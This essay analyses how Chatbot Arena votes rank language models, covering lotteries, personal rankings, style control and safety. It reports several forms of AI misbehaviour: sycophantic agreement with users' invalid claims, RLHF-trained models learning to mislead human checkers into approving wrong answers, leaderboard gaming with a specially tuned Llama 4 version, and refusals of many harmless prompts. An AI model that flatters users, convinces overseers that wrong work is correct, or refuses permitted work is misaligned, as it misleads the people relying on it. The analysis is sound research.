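One of these simulations based its voters on real votes from Arena. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading models and the 20 largest categories of prompt, and fitted a Bradley-Terry order to the votes in each category. They then simulated voters whose rankings varied around these 20 orders, with a parameter φ controlling how much. At φ = 0.1, each pair of models that a ranking reversed from its category's order made that ranking ten times less likely, so voters stayed close to the order.

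At φ = 0.1, the top four and top five models in the overall Bradley-Terry order violated stability. More than a quarter of the simulated voters preferred some other model to all of the top four. At φ = 0.5, only the top five failed. At φ = 0.9, every length passed because the voters no longer formed large groups with similar tastes. The new method passed at every length and setting, as did a simpler version that adds one model at a time and has no proven guarantee.

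The simulation shows that Arena's order could fail to reflect the preferences of a large group if people differed as much as prompt categories do. But one person may write both poems and code, so differences between categories aren't necessarily differences between people.

The method would also require Arena to change how it collects votes. Each person's next pair depends on earlier votes, so the method can't be run on stored data. The number of comparisons needed per person grows roughly in proportion to k, while Arena's public log averages fewer than four votes per voter code. The proof also assumes that each person has a fixed ranking and always votes by it, but people who judge the same pair of answers twice often change their vote.

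### A mix of models instead of a winner

A maximal lottery gives each model a probability, chosen so that a model drawn with those probabilities gets at least half the votes, on average, against any rival. Such a lottery always exists, even when majorities form a Condorcet cycle. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, it gives each of the three models a one-third chance. If one model beats every other, the lottery gives that model a probability of one. Adding exact copies of a model only splits its probability among the copies, so a developer gains nothing by entering near-identical versions.

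Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, point out that the result can depend heavily on who votes. In their example, English speakers prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each time by 80% to 20%. Spanish speakers have the same preferences except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, also by 80% to 20%, which makes a cycle.

Suppose 40% of the voters are English speakers. In the pooled votes, model 3 then beats model 1 with

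0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 80% = 56%

The cycle remains, and the lottery draws models 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of about 45.5%, 9.1% and 45.5%. Against model 1, it wins 50% of the votes when it draws model 1, 20% when it draws model 2 and 56% when it draws model 3. Weighted by those probabilities, its total is 50%, and it also gets 50% against each of the other two models.

With 51% English speakers, model 1 beats model 3 by 50.6% to 49.4%. It now beats everyone, so it gets the whole lottery.

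| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% English speakers | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 49% English speakers | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% English speakers | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust lottery | 66.7% | 33.3% | 0% |

A change of two percentage points in the makeup of the electorate cuts model 3's share of the lottery from nearly half to zero. Spanish speakers then get only model 1, even though they choose model 3 over it in 80% of their votes.

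Khalaf and colleagues' robust lottery avoids this by using each group's win rates separately. Its probabilities maximize the lowest win rate across all groups and rivals. Here, the lottery selects model 1 with probability two-thirds and model 2 with probability one-third, and it wins at least 40% of the votes in both groups against any rival. Any single model would win only 20% in its worst case.

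The robust lottery gives model 3 zero probability, although Spanish speakers prefer it to model 1, because English speakers dislike it and model 2 beats it in both groups. The lottery protects each group from a very bad result, but it doesn't give each group its favourite.

Khalaf and colleagues applied both methods to 37,109 Arena votes from 2025 on 23 models, which they divided by the language of the prompt. About 71% were in English and the rest in Polish, Russian and Chinese. The ordinary maximal lottery chose one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery chose a mix of four: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes they had held back for testing, the robust lottery raised win rates in the worst-served groups and lowered them modestly in the best-served ones. They found a similar trade-off between ethnic groups in HUMAINE.

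Which models belong in the mix is less certain than the general result. When the researchers resampled the votes, OpenAI's o3 also received a share. Some of the largest differences between languages rest on very few votes. Voters preferred Opus 4 to Gemini 2.0 Flash on English prompts and preferred Gemini in the other languages, but the Chinese figure comes from five votes. If voters really preferred Opus 4 on Chinese prompts 60% of the time, Gemini would still win a majority of five votes 32% of the time. The paper lists this pair because it had the highest rate of reversals, and choosing the most extreme of 253 pairs tends to select flukes.

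### A ranking for each prompt

In *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, Frick, Chen and colleagues (2025) let the scores depend on the prompt. A single ranking reflects little of how well models handle, for example, SQL (a language for querying databases), because only 0.6% of Arena's prompts involve it. A stable separate ranking takes 3,000 to 5,000 votes, so they estimate that Arena would have to collect about a million votes in total to get enough on SQL. Narrower topics would require even more.

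Prompt-to-Leaderboard trains a language model to predict Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. It replaces the part of the model that produces words with one that produces a score for each of 130 models, then trains it on up to 1.5 million Arena votes. The model's input is the prompt, without any of the answers. If the scores were the same for every prompt, they would form the ordinary leaderboard.

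Because the software was trained on many related prompts, it can estimate a ranking for a question nobody has asked before. Frick and colleagues also combine these estimates over a person's or company's past prompts to rank models for that kind of work. In their tests on Chinese and mathematical prompts, the combined ranking settled after 100 to 250 prompts.

On 41,507 votes kept out of training, the predictions improved on the ordinary leaderboard by several times as much as the leaderboard improved on guessing. Frick and colleagues also built routers, which send each prompt to the model with the highest predicted score, and entered them on Arena in January 2025. The best router scored 1389, against 1364 for the strongest single model it could use. With that gap, the router would be expected to win 54% of votes against the single model. The gap between their scores in the category where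 each did worst was 51 points.

All four routers beat the best single model, so the advantage probably isn't luck, though the 25-point figure may be slightly inflated because it comes from the best of the four. The best router was the second-smallest, which the researchers couldn't explain except by chance. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) also uses Arena prompts to study such routing, and it looks at steering answers with personalized instructions.

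A ranking for one prompt is a prediction, and it is hard to check directly because almost no one collects thousands of votes on a single prompt. It also can't account for differences between people who ask the same thing. If Ana and Ben both type "explain inflation", they get the same ranking even if she wants detail and he wants two sentences.

### A ranking for each person

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) fitted a separate ranking of up to 20 models to the votes of each person who had voted at least 25 times in an early Arena dataset, 115 people in all. It then compared each person's ranking with the overall one, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation was 0.04 with Bradley-Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings.

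Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking misleads most users. But a personal ranking from so few votes would look different from the overall one even if everybody had the same tastes. Someone who votes 60 times on 20 models sees each model about six times, and a win rate based on six votes has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Suppose the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 points. The expected correlation between true and measured win rates is then

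15 / √(15² + 20²) = 0.6

For someone with only 25 votes, it would be about 0.43. The 15 points are an assumption, but the calculation shows that noise alone could account for much of the gap between 0.43 and 1.

Both methods used the same votes, so the difference between them also suggests a problem with the measurement. If a model has won its only vote from someone, fitting Bradley-Terry by maximum likelihood pushes its score up without limit, so the software has to impose one. Elo moves a rating only a little after each vote, so a model with few votes stays near the middle. Gârbacea and colleagues instead suggest that Bradley-Terry may be more sensitive to individual tastes.

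The test of whether the correlations differed from zero doesn't settle whether users' rankings reflect personal taste. A more useful test would match each real user with an artificial one, created by drawing the same number of votes at random from everyone's votes. If the real users' rankings were further from the overall order than the artificial users' were, the extra distance would be evidence of personal taste.

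They also tried to predict personal rankings from the topics and writing style of a person's prompts. Compared with giving everyone the average ranking, this cut the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley-Terry. The improvement is probably overstated, because the test involved only 18 people and the researchers had chosen their software's design based on how well it performed for those same people.

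Measuring a person's ranking directly would take a long time. At ten votes a day, Ana would need 300 days to cast the 3,000 votes that Frick and colleagues consider the minimum for a stable ranking, and by then many of the models would be out of date. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest using a few of her prompts to match her with similar users, which is more practical but produces a group ranking again.

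### Publishing the spread

A website can also keep its overall score and show how much the result varies between groups of raters. Suppose model X wins 56% of its votes in each of two equally large groups, while model Y wins 82% in one and 34% in the other. Y comes first with an average of 58%, but anyone choosing a model for the second group would want to know that Y wins only 34% of its votes there.

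Some variation between groups is always due to chance, so the publisher should subtract it. With 100 votes per group, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If a model's win rates in ten such groups have a standard deviation of 6 points, the real spread is about

√(6² − 5²) = 3.3 points

With 25 votes per group, the standard error is 10 points, and an observed spread of 10 points could be entirely noise.

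Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that preferences on Arena vary so much that a few rankings should replace the overall one. They used about 89,000 decisive votes on 52 models to fit separate rankings by language, language family and type of task. Grok 4, one of the top five overall, came last in the ranking for Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew.

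By their count, 72% of the decisive votes cancel out, because another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. The same figure would result if every pair split 64 to 36, since the 36 votes for the weaker model would cancel 36 for the stronger one, removing 72 of every 100. Imperfect judgement alone could produce such a split, so the figure does not by itself show that voters deeply disagree.

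Moondra and colleagues then looked for a small set of rankings that "covers" most votes. A ranking covers a vote if it gives the actual winner at least a set chance of winning. Five rankings covered over 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking at the same threshold. They infer that most users belong to one of five clusters of preference.

This inference is doubtful, because a vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings predicted it, and nobody has to choose that ranking in advance. A ranking and its reverse, with wide gaps between the models, would cover nearly every vote even if voters had tossed coins. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they used to fit the rankings.

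Some of their groups had as few as 50 votes, which is fewer than two appearances per model, and scores fitted to so few votes tend to be far apart. In their data on creative writing in Italian, Llama 4 Maverick beat GPT-4.1 mini, and o3 beat a model from Amazon's Nova series. Nobody compared either of the first two models with either of the others, yet the fitted ranking put all four in order. However, grouping votes by language spread the scores more than grouping them at random, which suggests that language matters, as is likely anyway since some models write better Polish than others.

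Arena could also publish more about how good the answers are. Frick and colleagues use the "both are bad" votes to give the scale a fixed point, by imagining a "bad" model with a score of zero. The chance that a voter rejects both answers is then

P(both bad) = 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b)

where a and b are the two models' scores. If both scores are 0, a third of voters will reject both answers. If both are 2, only 6% will. Two leaderboards with the same gaps between models could then look different if one had much better answers. The fixed point would still drift if voters became harder to please, as Arena's did in 2024.

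### Does anyone want more than one answer?

A company buying a chatbot for its staff usually needs to pick one model, and a table of group results doesn't provide a single choice. Local stability still produces a single order, so it meets this need best. A lottery is awkward to follow literally, because two pupils who asked the same question could get different models. It works more naturally as a shortlist for a buyer to test, or as a guide for a service that offers several models.

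Publishing many rankings would also help marketing departments. If five equally good companies competed on 20 separate leaderboards, and chance alone decided each winner, each company would have a 99% chance of coming first on at least one. An overall score limits such selective boasting, which is a good reason to keep it and print the group results beside it.

Small groups are a problem for any method that focuses on the worst result. Even when ten groups like a model equally, sampling error usually makes the lowest result worse than the true rate. If a model's true win rate is 55% in all ten groups and the standard error is 5 points, the lowest result will average about 47%, so the model will seem to do badly with a group that likes it as much as the others do. Petrova and colleagues reduce this problem in HUMAINE by pulling uncertain group results towards the average, but this also hides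 some real differences in small groups.

Someone also has to choose the groups, and that choice can determine the result. Khalaf and colleagues grouped voters by prompt language because Arena's data contained no other group label. In its strictest form, their lottery gives the 2,565 Chinese-language votes as much protection as the 26,172 English ones. Dividing English speakers by age could produce a different mix. Someone must also choose the setting in their method that limits how much weight can move between groups. Local stability needs no list of groups, since it protects any sufficiently large set of people who prefer the same excluded model. But a group with less than a fifth of the voters has no guaranteed influence on the top five.

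Software can look for groups in the votes instead. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fit a mixture of several Bradley-Terry rankings to pooled comparisons. They mostly studied language models' choices, but also analysed human judgements about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, and needed the equivalent of about 2.6 rankings to describe them. Such a method can't always find the groups from pooled votes. For example, it would give the same answer for Haghtalab and colleagues' divided and varied populations, because the two have identical win rates for every pair.

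If Rosa likes encouragement, a personal ranking fitted to her votes would favour models that praise her café and don't mention the rent. In an overall ranking, people who want to hear about mistakes can at least outvote her. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) supports more detailed and user-defined leaderboards, but warns that preference votes tend to reward answers that seem helpful and only weakly constrain whether they are correct or honest. Rankings fitted to smaller sets of votes would have the same weakness.

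Preference votes do carry some information about which models get things right. Frick and colleagues' largest router, trained on such votes, was tested on LiveBench, a benchmark whose answers a program can check, and scored higher than any single model it could choose from. But those votes came from many people, so the result is less reassuring about a ranking fitted to Rosa's alone. A safer design would personalize matters of taste, such as length and tone, and count factual errors against a model in everyone's ranking. That would require checking the facts separately from the votes.

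## Is the preferred answer the better answer?

Researchers who check facts separately from votes can also measure how much voters already favor accurate answers. They can record the accuracy, length, tone and layout of thousands of answers and calculate which of these qualities correlate with winning.

### What accuracy is worth in votes

Fradkin, Si and Zervas did this in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, which appeared at the end of November 2026. They used 128,317 English-language battles between 105 models, taken from Arena's public votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025. For each answer, they recorded 13 style features, such as length, tables, emoji and how tentative it sounded. They also had a language model, GLM 5.2, score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10, with instructions to ignore style.

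When the two answers in a battle had different accuracy scores, the more accurate one won 58% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. But accurate answers may also be longer or tidier. To separate these effects, Fradkin and colleagues extended the Bradley-Terry formula. In their version, an answer's utility to a voter is roughly

utility = model effect + style effect − w × L(s)

Here s is the accuracy score, L(s) is what an answer with that score loses compared with a perfect 10, and w is how much accuracy matters to this voter on this prompt. On a typical prompt, w averages 1. The model effect covers whatever voters like about a model's answers beyond the recorded features. The difference between two utilities gives the chance that one answer beats the other, as in the ordinary formula.

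The estimated losses show how often a perfect answer would beat a flawed one from the same model in the same style, for a voter with average tastes:

| Accuracy score of the flawed answer | Loss L(s) | Wins for the perfect answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

Accuracy mattered more than any other quality measured, but mainly because voters reject answers that are badly wrong. An answer with an accuracy score of 6 or 7 may contain a minor error or an unsupported claim, but voters penalized these flaws only slightly, and extra length could make up for them. Other things being equal, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won 60% of the time. Judging by the spread of lengths in the data, that means roughly three times as long. The gain in utility from this extra length, 0.39, almost cancels the loss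 of 0.41 for an accuracy score of 6.

Voters varied widely in how much weight they gave accuracy. In the main version of the model, 16% gave it no weight, while a voter at the 75th percentile gave it 1.6 times the average weight. Accuracy also mattered less on prompts where the winning answers tended to be long and heavily formatted. For a prompt one standard deviation further in that direction, the penalty for inaccuracy was 42% smaller, so a perfect answer would beat one scoring 7 only 54% of the time.

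These differences may not be lasting traits of individual people. Fradkin and colleagues didn't follow voters from one battle to the next, so someone who seems not to care about accuracy may have cared but missed the error, or may have wanted something like a limerick, where accuracy matters little. A model in which 10% of people mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the votes about equally well.

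The accuracy scores are also uncertain. Fradkin and colleagues had a second language model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample. With the sample weighted to match the full data, the two models put an answer in the same band (low, middle or high) 81% of the time. When both models scored one answer in a battle above the other, they gave the same answer the higher score 84% of the time. Random scoring errors would usually make accuracy look less important to voters than it is. An error that both models share, such as scoring answers with a confident tone too high, could distort the result in either direction, and comparing their scores wouldn't reveal it.

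Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation in accuracy scores, and the rest was between answers from the same model. Among the 20 models with the most answers, average accuracy scores ranged from 6.5 to 8.8, so the choice of model matters, but even a good model may give a wrong answer.

### Better for whom?

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how much people would gain from a service that chose answers to suit them. Ten models answered 4,916 prompts, and the researchers simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from their estimates. They compared each way of choosing with always using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model with the highest average utility:

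| How the service chooses | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro | Average benchmark score of the chosen models |
|---|---|---|
| By the prompt | 54% | 68 |
| By the prompt and the user's tastes | 65% | 63 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro itself scored 70 on this benchmark index, which averages tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming. Choosing for each user therefore pleased people more but relied on models that do worse on tests. The chosen answers were not necessarily less accurate, because the service had all ten answers and their accuracy scores before it chose, and a weaker model sometimes gives the better answer.

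Part of the gain came from having ten answers to choose from. When the service knew the user's tastes but chose among ten answers from Gemini alone, the predicted win rate was still 61%. When it had to pick a model before seeing any answers, using the prompt and tastes learned from 40 earlier votes, the rate was 54%.

All these win rates are predictions, because no real person voted on the chosen answers. They also reflect whatever the original voters favored. In another test, Fradkin and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro what each simulated user liked, such as tables or short answers, and predicted that its answers would then win 68% of the time. Links accounted for 42% of the improvement over an ordinary Gemini answer. The choice model counts a link in an answer's favor whether or not it works, though a real user who clicked a dead link might regret the vote. The researchers warn that some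 of the added links may not work.

### Subtracting style

Style became a public controversy in the summer of 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked among the best on Chatbot Arena. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined its battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and found that GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style of lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests. That August, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control, which estimates what the ranking would be if all answers had the same length and formatting.

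Style control adds a term to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b + g × z))

As before, a and b are the models' scores. The new variable z measures how much the two answers differ in some feature of style, and g is the weight voters give to that difference. For length,

z = (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

which the software then rescales. Dividing by the total makes 40 words against 20 count as a large difference and 520 against 500 as a tiny one. The software estimates g from the same votes as the scores. This is possible because each model's answers vary in length. If models tend to win more often when their answers happen to be longer than usual, g is positive.

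LMSYS used four features and found that length mattered far more than the rest. Its weight was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Suppose model X wins 60% of its votes against model Y, and its answers are longer by one unit on the rescaled measure. X's lead is ln(60/40), or 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of that, and from the remaining 0.156 the formula predicts that X would win 54% of votes if the answers were equally long. On Arena's scale, its lead would shrink from 70 points to 27.

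When LMSYS controlled for all four features, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. ChatGPT-4o stayed first.

This correction can remove too much. In LMSYS's example, a model writes out its reasoning step by step, which can make its answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression would then treat some of the improvement as an effect of length and subtract it. To measure the effect of length itself, a researcher could randomly show voters either a padded or a concise version of the same answer. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomized trials.

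Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), which describes a ranking that competed with Arena's, has a clearer example. Answers 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the ones they were compared with won 67% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Voters also tended to prefer answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they associated the wait with more thorough work. When Scale AI controlled for loading time, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before answering fell from 2nd to 7th. The correction was right if voters were only impressed by the delay, but it removed some of the credit for better answers if the extra reasoning improved them.

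Style control can also remove too little, since it adjusts only for the features on its list. Arena later experimented with adding emoji and tone, and found that very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7, which writes more soberly, rose. However, tone isn't always superficial. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some people had asked the chatbot to insult them as a joke.

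A single weight for each feature also can't account for differences between tasks and people. Fradkin and colleagues estimated that 9% of users prefer shorter answers, and that the average user's preference for length depends on the prompt. In August 2025, Arena went back to the ordinary formula for its search leaderboard after noticing that style had different effects there.

Even a perfect correction for style wouldn't make the votes more sensitive to errors. If voters can't tell a correct answer from an equally long wrong one, they will choose each about half the time, and there is no difference in length to correct for.

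### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, which Willison quoted, said that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. This was not the version Meta had released for download. The experimental version ranked 2nd and the released one 32nd, according to Goedecke, in *Why are model arena leaderboards dominated by slop?*

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also promised to update its policies. Meta replied that it experimented with all kinds of versions. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama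 4 benchmark* noted that LMArena's rules hadn't specifically forbidden customized models.

Nobody has shown that any of the votes were fake. If the better answer is the one people choose, the experimental Maverick was a better chatbot than the released one, and Meta's offence was advertising a score for a model that people couldn't download. Arena came close to this view a few weeks later, when it responded to Singh and colleagues' criticism of private testing by saying that any sizeable boost in score "has to come from substantial model improvements". But Arena's earlier analysis of tone and emoji had lowered the experimental Maverick's ranking, which makes sense only if some of what voters liked shouldn't count.

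A drop of 30 places between two versions of a model suggests that tuning for conversation can greatly affect rank. It doesn't show how much of the effect came from emoji and length, since Meta may have changed other things too.

Goedecke suggests that people who compare answers just to compare them are easily impressed by style, while someone trying to fix a program soon prefers whichever model gets it working fastest. He doesn't test this, but it would explain why programmers admired Claude's Sonnet models in 2024 even though the models did poorly on the leaderboard. In Liang and colleagues' study, shoppers' ratings fell once they learned how their purchases had turned out, which shows a similar gap between a first impression and an informed preference.

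### Do voters reward flattery?

A model can also please voters by agreeing with them. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when correction is called for. Because agreement is often right, a test for sycophancy must account for whether the user's claim is sound. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on three sets of human choices in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They had a language model classify each user's claim, for example as valid, contested or invalid, and grade each answer from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit approval).

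Their main measure is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other, minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

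The gaps are small partly because the two answers often agreed with the user equally. When they differed, Arena voters chose the answer that agreed with the user more 59% of the time (28.4 out of 48.2), compared with 52% in Community Alignment.

Some of this preference is harmless, since voters should prefer an answer that accepts a valid claim. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.2 points on Arena. The preference is more worrying for invalid claims about morals and personal relationships, such as that reading a partner's private messages is fine because the partner has seemed distant. For these claims, the gap was 23.4 points on Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where raters slightly favoured the answer that agreed less.

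These figures are each based on more than 100 comparisons, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues don't give the exact number beside each one. If there were only 100 comparisons, about half of them equal, the margin of error on the Arena figure would be about 13 points either way. The preference for agreement would still almost certainly be real, but its size would be quite uncertain.

Differences between the datasets could explain the contrast. Arena's voters ask their own questions and may have wanted support in a real quarrel, while HH-RLHF's crowdworkers only had to imagine that they had written the request. Community Alignment used paid raters and answers designed to reflect different values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its raters may have judged the answers more by values than by personal liking. Both the sycophancy study and Community Alignment come from Meta, which has an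 interest in the dataset looking good. The overall gap was also smallest in Community Alignment when two other language models were used as graders.

These results don't support the claim that people always reward flattery. On Arena, though, the gap grew from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, while in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

Personalized answers could make sycophancy worse. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that putting a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A model can use a profile to present the right answer in a format the user likes, such as a table, but if the profile includes her beliefs, the model may give the answer she expects instead.

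### Citations that nobody opens

Some models search the web and cite the pages they used, which ought to make their answers easier to check. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on pairs of such answers in *Search Arena*. Voters tended to prefer answers with more citations. For about 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to compare each claim with its cited page, then estimated how good and bad citations affected votes, using the same kind of regression that is used for style control.

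Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as citations that supported the claim (weights of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect, although voters who read them should have held them against the answer. The study is correlational, and answers with many loosely related sources may have been better in other ways. Still, the simplest explanation is that most voters noticed the citations without opening them.

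Voters responded to the kind of source cited as well as the number of citations. They tended to prefer answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media, and to dislike those that cited Wikipedia. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the rejected answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or out of date for a news story. The preference for longer answers was also less than half as strong when people wanted a single fact. So voters do reward some kinds of relevance, even if they don't check sources.

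### When experts disagree with voters

Miroyan and colleagues also had three experts judge 100 of the comparisons. Excluding ties, the experts chose the same answer as the original voter 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. That is lower than the 73% to 83% that Chiang and colleagues found for their graduate students on ordinary Arena battles, though with a sample of 100, the 68% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way.

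The other 32% aren't all mistakes by voters. The voter wrote the prompt and knows what she wanted from it, while an expert has to guess. Miroyan and colleagues therefore say they don't treat the preferred answer as objectively correct. They used the experts only to check that voters weren't choosing at random.

In an attack on LMArena, the data company Surge AI draws a much harsher conclusion. It reported that it had examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It says that voters skim for two seconds and reward length, bold text and emoji over accuracy. Surge sells AI developers training data and ratings from careful, paid raters, so it gains if developers stop trusting volunteers.

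Without knowing how Surge treated ties, it is hard to say what 52% means. In Fradkin and colleagues' data, voters chose the left answer 34% of the time, the right one 35%, a tie 17% and "both are bad" 15%. Two people who chose independently at those rates would agree on

0.34² + 0.35² + 0.17² + 0.15² = 0.29

or 29% of battles, and disagree on 71%. If Surge used all four options, 52% disagreement is much better than chance and corresponds to a kappa of about 0.27. If it counted only votes for one answer or the other, 52% means that voters did no better than a coin in its judgement, which is hard to reconcile with the two expert studies. Surge doesn't say how it chose the votes, who reviewed them, whether those people knew which answer had won, or how often they agreed with each other.

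Surge's two examples are more convincing than its percentage. In one, a voter preferred an answer claiming that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, so the preferred answer was wrong. The example shows that voters sometimes prefer wrong answers, but Surge picked it to make a point, so it can't show how common such votes are.

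### What voters can check

Experiments that plant errors or control what raters see can help show why raters prefer one answer to another. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowdworkers, experts and language models compare deliberately flawed answers, and found that answers with factual errors got better ratings than ones that were too short or ungrammatical. In 2023, Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo reported in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that overall preference scores gave too little weight to factual errors, and that an assertive tone made crowdworkers less likely to notice these errors.

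Training on such judgements can make the problem worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024), people had only a few minutes to check each answer to hard reading and programming questions. After training, the models were no better at the tasks, but they were better at convincing people that their answers were correct, and people approved wrong answers more often.

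Votes can still favour the correct answer when most voters don't check. Suppose a correct answer is up against a wrong one that looks more impressive. A share d of voters notice the error and choose the correct answer. The others go by appearance, and 60% of them choose the wrong one. The correct answer's share of the votes is then

d + 0.4 × (1 − d)

| Voters who notice the error | Votes for the correct answer |
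|---|---|
| 0% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% |
| 17% | 50% |
| 50% | 70% |
| 90% | 94% |

The correct answer wins a majority if more than about one voter in six notices the error in the other answer. If fewer do, collecting more votes only makes the wrong result more certain. Votes are therefore more trustworthy when voters can easily spot errors.

For some requests, a voter can judge everything that matters from the answer itself, so her choice is good evidence of quality. She can tell whether a birthday poem made her laugh, whether a summary kept to 100 words, or whether the button on a web page works.

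Users can easily find other errors if they make the effort to check, such as a mistake about the size of a cake pan, an irrelevant citation or a mistake about the rent in Rosa's lease. In these cases a website could improve the votes by making answers easier to check, for instance by showing the cited passage next to the claim or asking the user to vote again after she has tried the advice.

Voters can't judge some answers even when they have plenty of time. Goedecke asked two models about Lord Cornwallis's policies in British-ruled India and got two long answers that broadly agreed but stressed different motives. He couldn't say which was better. A historian of the period might be able to, but few visitors to Arena are historians, and people usually ask such questions because they lack that expertise.

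He argues that this becomes more common as models improve. Anyone could see GPT-3.5 making mistakes, but the mistakes that remain in a stronger model's answers are harder to find. If so, fewer voters will notice the errors that separate the leading models, and more of the votes between them will depend on length, tone and agreement.

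## Does a high place in the ranking show that a model is safe?

A factual error at least disappoints the user who discovers it, but some unsafe answers give users exactly what they wanted. Suppose someone asks two models for a text message that will trick pensioners into revealing their bank details, and only one model writes it. The fraudster votes for that model, and the vote doesn't reflect the harm to the pensioners because they take no part in the rating.

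Voters can also miss harm in other ways. A model may do something dangerous so rarely that few voters see it, or the damage may come weeks after the vote. An agent (a model that uses tools such as a browser to carry out a task) may do harm that its final message doesn't mention. Asking voters directly about safety doesn't solve this, since HUMAINE's participants called a tie 65% of the time when asked about trust, ethics and safety.

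### What voters make of refusals

Refusals are the most direct test of whether voters reward caution. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena votes on single-prompt conversations. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier, which correctly classified about 88% of the answers held out of its training.

The classifier separates ethical refusals, where the model declines because the request is harmful, illegal or inappropriate, from technical refusals, where it declines because it can't do the task, for example because it has no access to today's gold price. An answer with a disclaimer mentions such a concern but still attempts the task.

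| Kind of answer | Number | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 87,054 | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| With an ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 28% | 34% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 41% | 51% |

Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against a normal answer, and technical refusals won 13%. Refusals tend to be short, and some models refuse more than others. After adjusting for such differences, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21.

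This is enough to affect a model's rank. If a tie counts as half a win, ethical refusals scored 28.5% and normal answers 51.5%, a difference of 23 percentage points. A model that refuses 3% of requests on ethical grounds would lose about 0.7 percentage points of its win rate, or 5 points on Arena's scale. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Argon by only 7 points on that scale. The estimate assumes that voters still react to refusals as they did with the older models in Pasch's data.

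Voters may have been right to dislike many of these refusals. OpenAI's moderation software, which looks for hateful, violent, sexual or illegal content, did not flag 70% of the prompts that models refused on ethical grounds. Some of these prompts were requests for lighthearted jokes or help with cheating in a video game. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time and lost 43% on prompts that the software did flag, compared with 7% and 55% on the others.

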